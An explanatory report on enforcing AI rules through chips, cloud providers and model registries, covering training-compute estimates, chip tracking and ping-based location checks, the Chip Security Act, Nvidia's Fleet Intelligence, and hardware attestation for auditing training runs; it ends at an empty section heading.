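# Enforcing AI rules through chips, cloud providers and model registries, and the audits they depend on

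## What it means to enforce AI rules through chips, clouds and models

Many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) govern how people use it. For example, a lender may not let a credit-scoring program discriminate. Another approach applies rules earlier, to the specialized chips that AI systems run on, the data centers that rent out those chips, and the companies that train models there. Researchers call the hardware side of this approach compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system, or the hardware that supplies it.

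In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) treat such rules as a supplement to rules on use. They argue that rules on use cannot contain the gravest risks alone. One copy of a model needs little hardware, so regulators cannot realistically find every computer that runs it. The harm can also occur far from where the model runs, as when someone uses a model to design a pathogen and then shares the design.

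Verification is checking whether someone follows a rule, while enforcement is preventing or penalizing a breach. In nuclear non-proliferation, different bodies do these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

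### From the chip factory to the user

A company that wants to train a language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, depends on several firms it may never deal with. ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to manufacture chips, and a designer such as Nvidia in the United States sells the chips. An authority with power over these firms can see how many chips leave the factory and who first buys them. It can also block a sale, as US export controls do. However, it does not know what the chips will compute, and it loses track of them after a resale unless someone is required to report it.

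The chips then go into a data center, which is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site that size needs permits and a large power connection, which officials can refuse, and it is usually visible in satellite images. But most large data centers hold general-purpose hardware, so you can't tell from a photograph of the building whether anyone trains AI inside.

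Most developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which can see much more of how the chips are used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined the data that providers already collect for billing and for running their equipment. They concluded that a provider could probably distinguish a large training run from other work and measure how much compute it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. It can, however, cut the customer off in the middle of a run. Oversight is weaker when a company such as Google or Meta uses its own data centers, because the company then keeps the records of its own use. Heim and colleagues would therefore count internal use as if an outside customer had bought it.

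The developer holds the best evidence: the code, the training data, intermediate copies of the model and the test results. An authority sees only what the developer volunteers or is legally required to hand over. With the right legal powers, the authority can order tests, forbid a training run or hold back a release.

Once training ends, the trillion parameters have their final values, the model's weights, which are stored in a file. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring AI chips, Shavit (2023) concedes that people can then copy a forbidden model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics cards. Changing a model is also cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with $200 and a single graphics processor. So an authority has to act before anyone outside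 the developer gets the file, by requiring strong security or forbidding publication.

Finally, most users reach a model through a service whose operator can log accounts and refuse requests. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, so an authority that watches large data centers could notice mass deployment but would miss a small group running its own copy of a model.

### Why regulators look to compute

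The case for enforcing AI rules through compute rests partly on how important compute is to AI development. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years. The price of a given amount of computing halved only about every two years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and building bigger clusters, which also made the largest projects easier to notice.

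The rest of the case is practical. A chip is a physical object that its holder can disconnect, and while one customer's program is using its capacity, nobody else can. A 2023 essay in Asterisk magazine, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, quotes OpenAI researchers who described the materials behind chips as "countable, trackable, and inspectable". Ideas and data are harder to control. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and a published dataset or training method is no easier to recall. Skilled people are scarce, but freedom of thought and association rightly limits how far a state may control them.

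Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI and the resulting trained model on four properties, using their own judgment rather than measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
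| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Rules on AI chips are easier to enforce largely because a few firms dominate the supply chain, so an authority can regulate those firms instead of pursuing thousands of buyers. In 2020 TSMC had roughly 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. Around 2023 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors, and ASML had no competitor in its most advanced chipmaking machines. The rules can also be narrow, covering high-end AI chips for data centers but not phones, laptops and game consoles. By the same study's estimate, those AI chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

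The leverage that chips give regulators is not permanent. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which so few firms make these chips is ending, while some of the hardware features regulators would want could take up to eight years to develop and spread. Denying chips to a country also gives it a reason to build its own supply chain.

A deeper objection is that compute is only a proxy for capability, and a loose one for specialized systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, a small fraction of what a leading language model needs. Better algorithms also reduce the compute required for any given capability each year. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable model will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models.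 That is a good answer for a regulator who wants early sight of new capabilities, but it doesn't help one who wants to keep a known dangerous capability out of circulation for good, because each year more people can afford to reproduce it. Training spread over many small sites would further weaken the case for compute-based rules. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought this was technically infeasible on a massive scale, but two years later Ansari lists it among the main threats to such rules.

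### How to measure a training run

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organization that tracks AI trends, gives two ways to estimate how many of them a run took. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues show where the 6 comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens are counted each time. The company's trillion-parameter model reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

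The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts utilization at 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure used in several legal thresholds, would need about 32,500 H100 chips to finish in 90 days. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 396 trillion at 40% utilization. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip would therefore perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues use for the H100, the chips would need some 41 megawatts, not counting cooling. At the same study's rental price of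 $5.60 per chip per hour, they would cost roughly $390 million. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed, but a run of this size is still an industrial-scale project.

The estimate in this example also depends heavily on utilization, which is uncertain. With the same 32,500 chips and the same 90 days, 30% utilization gives 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and 50% gives 1.25 × 10^26. Both utilization rates are ordinary, but only the second puts the run above a threshold of 10^26. An official who knows only the number of chips and the dates cannot tell whether the run exceeded it. The official also needs performance logs, or else the parameter and token counts, which give a second estimate to compare with the first. The European Commission (2025) provides for both methods, which it calls hardware-based and architecture-based, in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models.

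### Registry, audit, license, sanction

Debates about AI rules often conflate registries, audits, licenses and sanctions. A registry is an official list of chips, developers, models or auditors, with stated information about each. An authority can use it to see who and what exists, according to whoever filed the entry. An audit tests whether a claim is true. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. Independence distinguishes an audit from a company's report on itself. A license is permission in advance, which an authority can refuse. A sanction follows a breach, and the Asterisk essay lists fines, criminal penalties, confiscation of chips and the termination of a training run.

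Registries and licenses are easy to confuse. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME²D Model* (2025), a framework for comparing AI laws, uses the phrase "licensing (registration)" for the work of the US Food and Drug Administration. But the legal effects are very different, because a developer that only has to register can carry on once it files its entry, while one that needs a license must wait for the regulator's decision. Registration is not evidence that a model is safe. Critics of licensing warn that it would shut out new competitors and let large companies capture the regulator, but this criticism applies much less to registries.

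The instruments depend on each other. Suppose a law demands safety tests for every model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and fines developers who skip them. The company from the earlier example skips the tests and reports a run of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exempt it. To fine the company, the authority must show that the figure is false, so an auditor compares the cloud provider's chip-hours and performance logs with the size of the model and its training data, and estimates that the run used 10^26 FLOP. The auditor knew which records to check only because a registry entry named the developer, the model and the data center.

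Existing law mostly does not provide for audits. Ansari reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

There are partial ways around the sequence. An employee may reveal an unregistered project, although investigators must then establish what exists before they can test anything. A law can treat refusing to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, an option that Baker and colleagues take from nuclear practice. Some proposed chips would not run forbidden work, so the same device would both check and enforce.

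### Declared and undeclared compute

Even if an auditor proves the company's report accurate, the audit covers only what the company reported. Suppose the data center holds 50,000 chips and the declared run used 32,500 of them. At the same utilization, the other 17,500 could have performed another 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in those 90 days, and the records of the declared run would not show it.

Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two questions before describing six layers of checks for rival states. The first is whether the declared uses of compute are described truthfully, and the second is whether there are undeclared uses. To answer the first, a verifier has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims and that the test results are genuine. To answer the second, the verifier has to account for the time of every chip in the known data centers,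 and then rule out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar list: find the compute, check that known compute is not running a large training job, and check that evaluations are authentic.

Checking a declared use requires access to logs, code and perhaps the model itself, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Evidence of undeclared use also comes from outside the company, from chip sales, electricity demand, satellite images and informants, and it will have gaps. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. A secret training run small enough to use only those chips could escape detection.

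Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part, because a developer that means to break a rule will take the route with the lowest risk of discovery. By that reasoning, if undeclared training runs are hard to detect, very exact audits of declared runs would mainly lead such a developer to leave the run off its declaration.

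## Tracking where AI chips are

A developer that wants to hide a training run needs chips that nobody expects it to have. An authority could make such chips harder to get if it knew where the legally sold ones were. But in 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had no information about where Nvidia's high-end chips were after sale, according to TechSpot. Most proposals for tracking chips combine a registry with a way to check that each chip is at its registered location.

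### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry would hold one entry for each chip, and several parties would have to keep it up to date.

| Item in the entry | Who would report it | What an official could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number or device key | Chip designer | Whether a chip on site is the one on the list |
| Owner and end-user | Seller and buyer | Whether the user needs an export license |
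| Site | Owner | Where an inspection should find the chip |
| Transfers | Old and new owner | Whether the two reports agree |
| Inspections | Inspector | When someone last confirmed the chip's presence |
| Retirement | Owner and recycler | Whether a "scrapped" chip is in use again |

A device key is a secret number stored inside a chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. It identifies a chip better than a serial number on a label, because a smuggler can move the label to another board.

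The Commerce Department would probably run the registry in the United States. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would allow but not require the department to keep a record of exported AI chips, with the location and current end-user of each. The version that Huizenga (2026) offered to the House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would let the department demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips.

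Suppose a cloud provider in Johor, Malaysia, registers 10,000 chips and then sells 500 of them to a smuggler. Neither side reports the transfer, so the registry still shows 10,000 chips in Johor until someone checks. If an inspector picks 60 entries at random and asks to see those chips, she has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. Smaller sales are harder to catch. If only 50 chips are gone, 60 checks would find a missing one about a quarter of the time, and she would need about 580 to reach 95%.

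Those odds assume that the inspector tests the chip itself and not just the server case. In 2026 US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy server shells, and the real servers were shipped onward after inspections. An inspector who required each selected chip to sign a message would not have accepted an empty shell.

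### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Inspectors have to travel, so most proposals add a check that works over the internet. The idea is to measure how quickly the chip answers. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, outlined the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In more detail, the check runs as follows:

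1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer. With the matching public key, which the registry can supply, it confirms that the chip's private key produced the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance that the signal could have covered.

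Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot record a reply in advance and play it back. The conversion is simple:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server receives a reply 10 milliseconds after sending a message, whatever replied is within 1,500 km, because the signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second. Light in optical fiber travels at only about 200,000 km a second, which gives a limit of about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since part of the route could be a radio link, where signals travel nearly as fast as light in a vacuum. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables don't run straight and both the network equipment and the chip take time to respond.

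For the chips in Johor, the obvious place for a landmark server is neighboring Singapore, about 2,200 km from the nearest point of mainland China. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out the mainland. A 20-millisecond reply does not, because light could travel 3,000 km each way in that time, though a signal in fiber could travel only 2,000 km and would fall just short. Network congestion could easily delay a reply from Johor by that much, so the server should repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

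The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. As a commentary in the Washington Examiner points out, tampering therefore widens the area where the chip might be, which would itself look suspicious. A simple relay fails because of the same limit. If a computer in Johor forwards the challenge to a chip in China and passes the answer back, the extra journey adds a measurable delay.

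IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judges this method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. Tim Fist, a former engineer who has studied chip smuggling, expects it to locate chips with country-level precision. That is enough to rule out China for a chip in Johor, but may not be for one in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border. A reply from Hanoi would have to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds, and the chip could take that long just to sign it.

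### What a fast reply proves

A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's key was within the distance limit at that moment. If someone has copied the key, that may not have been the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then leave an ordinary computer in Johor to answer the pings while the chip works in China.

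Their remedy is to identify each chip by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognized chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. This is promising, but a registry would have to tell apart many thousands of chips of the same model and continue to do so as the chips age.

A ping also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips will all pass a location check. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access addresses such rentals through cloud providers.

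Pings also reveal little until someone installs the chip and switches it on. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that this leaves a gap during shipping and warehousing. It also considers video inspections, in which an auditor directs a walk through the site, but finds them easier to fake than on-site inspections, for example with a synthetic video feed. It suggests using pings to detect problems first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

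A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network with no outside connection. The official can look up whom to ask in the registry, and an inspection can settle the matter if the owner's explanation is doubtful.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections and concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections. This combination makes sense because pings can cover every connected chip at little cost, while an inspection can expose a copied key.

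### What the smuggling evidence shows

Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally far exceed the number investigators have documented. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. Those chips would have made up about 10% of the country's capacity for training AI models, though high-end estimates put the share at 40%. This range is too wide to say with confidence how much smuggling has helped Chinese developers.

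The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) traced some of the routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors on regional trade routes in transactions between 2022 and 2025. Prosecutors allege a far larger sum, $2.5 billion, in the Super Micro case, though the available reports do not show that they have proved it.

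In a statement to MIT Technology Review, quoted in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia called the known diversion of chips insignificant, a drop in the ocean compared with the computing capacity China already has. Nvidia was referring only to the diversion that authorities and journalists had found, which is necessarily less than the total. If the 10% estimate for 2024 is roughly right, the same description would be hard to defend for all diversion.

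Location checks would not stop every evasion of chip controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts allegations that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. The alleged deception was about whom TSMC was making the chips for, so accurate location reports would have helped only if someone had already known that the buyer was a front.

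The most disputed case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that C4ADS linked to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. The United States is conducting a criminal investigation into the company over alleged chip smuggling to China, and Singapore is investigating it too. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has promised to cooperate with the US authorities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, saying "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew of chip diversion.

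A count by the seller is weak evidence here. Nvidia earns money from Megaspeed's orders, and Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, although he returned 11 days later. Even an accurate count goes out of date. In April the landlord of Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. That is enough for about 55,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling, at the roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip that Sastry and colleagues assume. Any chips Megaspeed had there had to be moved, so a count made before April no longer shows where they are. To establish where the chips are now, an independent inspector would need the list of chips sold to Megaspeed and would have to make each one, or a random sample, sign a message at its present site.

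### The Chip Security Act

The bill that would legally require such checks is now close to passing. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced their version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 in March 2026, and in June Representative Bill Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

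By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the combined version. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that the last approval came on December 3 from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Eastland's unnamed sources said that negotiators had made minimal changes. As of December 4, Congress had not published the final text or passed the combined bill, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. The details below come from Huizenga's June amendment, so the final law may differ.

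The duty would apply to AI chips for data centers, and to computers containing them, when someone exports them from the United States, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Each product would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country of concern. The amendment gives Commerce several options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
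- periodic certifications that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, with proof of continuous and secure control where a US company certifies;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware, the low-level software that runs a device;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a country of concern.

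Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could rely on pings in Johor but require inspections in Hanoi. It could also accept a company's certification where an independent check was possible.

| Deadline | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days after enactment | Must publish proposed regulations |
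| 1 year after enactment | Must issue the final rule and begin requiring the mechanisms |
| 2 years after enactment, then annually for 3 years | Must assess whether the mechanisms need strengthening |
| Within 2 years of completing an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms |

If the bill becomes law in December 2026, exporters may have until December 2027 to comply. The original deadline was 180 days, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows lawmakers extending it to a year. That draft also required license holders to promptly report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but under the June 2026 amendment, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement. Without one, a company whose chip failed a location check might have no new duty to tell the government.

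Another weakness in the list of mechanisms is that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could hide violations before the inspectors arrive (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman is a self-described amateur, but the point follows from the wording, and the Super Micro allegations show why it matters. Commerce could still require surprise visits in its regulations, since nothing in the amendment prevents them.

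The amendment provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for location checks, so pings would have to use what the chips already contain.

The amendment also leaves some chips uncovered. Its requirements do not apply to chips in the United States, so a smuggler who buys chips there and ships them straight to China may be moving hardware with no location check and no entry in the record. Chips already abroad when the rule took effect would be covered only when someone re-exported or transferred them. Commerce could also waive the requirements altogether if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness,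 and if it sent Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has itself begun to require some customers to track where their chips are. Its tool, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, is a software agent that customers install on their servers and that runs in the background. It collects telemetry (regular readings on the hardware's condition and operation), keeps an inventory of the chips, and can verify a chip's identity through attestation, a statement that the hardware signs with its own key. Nvidia estimates where the chips are by combining the telemetry with network delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

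Nvidia designed its Fleet Intelligence software to help customers manage their data centers, and installing it was at first voluntary. The company later required it of Southeast Asian cloud providers that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require all neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the software is free and that the announcement matters most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

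Under the new policy, Nvidia would use the system to verify the identity and location of chips when BIS inspects them. It also plans to visit customers after delivery to check that the equipment is still at the authorized site. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties a customer would face, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Presumably it could refuse to sell more chips, which would matter a great deal to a growing cloud provider but very little to a company set up to smuggle one large order.

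Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, but it has not said how many chips the policy should cover in total, so outsiders cannot tell what share this is. 100,000 chips is about three times the 32,500 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 alone.

Fleet Intelligence also falls short of a public registry, because Nvidia runs it and its customers install it. A regulator using it would depend on Nvidia's records about its own customers, which is the same problem as with the Megaspeed count. An independent landmark server and a list of device keys held by Commerce would reduce that dependence.

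### Is it feasible, and is it safe?

The US chip industry has opposed a legal duty to track its products. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Supporters reply that the parts already exist. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips can already sign messages and communicate over a network, so Nvidia would need only a firmware update to connect them to landmark servers. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

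Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia privately agrees that chip tracking is feasible. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes his account. The representatives never put their answer in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence, but less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to install software that estimates location partly from network delays.

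Location checks are therefore more fairly described as untested than infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. A demonstration on a handful of H100s shows that the timing works, but it doesn't show how well the system would resist an owner with physical access to the chip and a strong financial reason to extract its key. AI Frontiers argues that even an imperfect check would be a useful early signal, because BIS could direct its inspections to suspicious sites. A company that distrusted pings could instead ask Commerce to accept audits, which are an established method.

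Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and many foreign governments fear that American chips might contain one. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features. That overstates the text, because the amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch but does not prohibit one either, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

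To check a chip's location by ping, a server needs only a signed reply and the time it took, so the customer's code and data can stay out of the exchange. Any software that answers outside messages could still contain flaws, and Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Department to study whether stronger mechanisms might introduce new vulnerabilities. The risk also depends on how much else the software does, since an agent that gathers telemetry from across a data center gives an intruder more to steal than a program that only signs random numbers.

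Even if a location check worked perfectly and found a chip in China, the owner could disconnect it from the internet and keep using it, and the US government would have no way to switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect.

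## Chips that report or restrict what they compute

A chip can enforce the kind of license Foster proposes only if it can distinguish a genuine license from a forgery and its owner cannot replace the software that checks licenses. Some AI chips already contain the parts for this, because cloud customers want proof that nobody else can read their data. The same parts could produce evidence of what a chip has computed, which a location check does not provide.

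### How a chip could prove its work

Take the company that trains its trillion-parameter model on 32,500 H100s for 90 days. To prove to an auditor what it had done, it would rely on five steps:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret "root" key into each chip. An auditor can trace the chip's later signatures back to this key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and will not run firmware without a valid signature. This is secure boot. A related feature, rollback protection, blocks older signed versions, which may contain known flaws.
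3. The chip signs an attestation that identifies it and the firmware it has loaded.
4. The training program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or change. The industry calls this confidential computing.
5. The processors sign a log of the code and data that the company loads, recorded as hashes. A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same one.

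*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab does the last step. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign both a record of the software present at the start and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs whatever the developer loads later.

The auditor receives the signed log, and the company gives her the files whose hashes it records. She recomputes the hashes, and if they match the log, she has good evidence that these chips ran this program on this data and produced these weights. From the parameter and token counts in the files, she can calculate that the run used 10^26 FLOP, so the company could not pass it off as 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid safety tests.

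She does not learn what the company's other chips were doing. Confidential computing makes a record hard to forge, but it doesn't stop the company from running different software that keeps no record. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this gap with secure boot, which would make chips permanently accept only firmware that records every job. The company could also have done some of the computing behind the model elsewhere and fed the results into the run disguised as training data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe this problem as unsolved in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, though they expect a solution.

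The company may also refuse to show anyone its code and data. For that case, Petrie and colleagues propose that the hardware issue "receipts" recording how many FLOP each chip contributed to each intermediate result. Trusted software would add them up. Each H100 in this run would report about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and the auditor would receive a single signed statement that the run used at least 10^26 FLOP. Because intermediate results pass through many chips, the software must avoid counting any operation twice. This approach can verify a claim about FLOP but not a claim that the model is safe, because nobody can yet define safety precisely enough for a chip to check it.

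The size of this run is another obstacle. In April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version of confidential computing worked only within a single server, while the run would fill about 4,000 eight-chip servers. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation might encrypt the fast links between chips. In *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out to extend Arm's version of confidential computing to accelerators, the class of chip that includes AI chips.

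Petrie and Aarne estimated from the H100's specifications, not from measurements, that encrypting all traffic on the fast links would use about 3% of the chip's computing capacity. Encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would use about 0.5%, and encrypting everything that moves in and out of the chip's memory about 11%. On a run that costs $390 million, 3% is about $12 million and 11% about $43 million. They roughly guess that a 5% increase in cost would be acceptable where a regulation requires it. By that standard, encrypting both connections would be acceptable, but encrypting memory would need dedicated circuits that do the work more efficiently.

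### Fingerprints of the weights

Much of the work on chips that record their own activity builds on Shavit's 2023 proposal, which drew on an earlier method for proving that a developer had carried out a training run. He wanted chips to record occasional samples instead of a full log. The firmware would pause the chip at random moments, copy the portion of the weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and keep a hash of the copy as a fingerprint. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the pause was coming could swap in harmless weights.

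Later, an inspector would pick chips at random and read their fingerprints. For each chip, the company would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the data, settings and intermediate results that led to them. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could invent a false transcript that led to exactly the same millions of values, and that tests, including re-running parts of the training, would expose an attempt.

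Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year, which by Shavit's figures is enough for 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip picked at random has a 4% chance of belonging to the secret run. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that this one took at least one in the past 30 days is 1 − e^−3, or 95%. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections over the year have a 90% chance of finding some. Smaller runs need far more inspections:

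| Compute in the secret run (FLOP) | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

A snapshot taken before the run crosses the legal threshold is not evidence of a violation, so these odds apply to a developer that goes on to use twice the permitted compute. Even so, the number of inspectors needed to monitor large runs is manageable. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

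AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell these from AI training. He would therefore exempt some chips from monitoring at first. Even with better inspection, the proposal's guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner allows the inspector to monitor.

Later developers have mostly built on confidential computing instead of random snapshots. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have worked on signed records of how a model was trained. Baker and colleagues note that a limited version is available as open-source software. In April 2026, Ansari still described Shavit's protocol as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

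### Licenses and limits on linking chips

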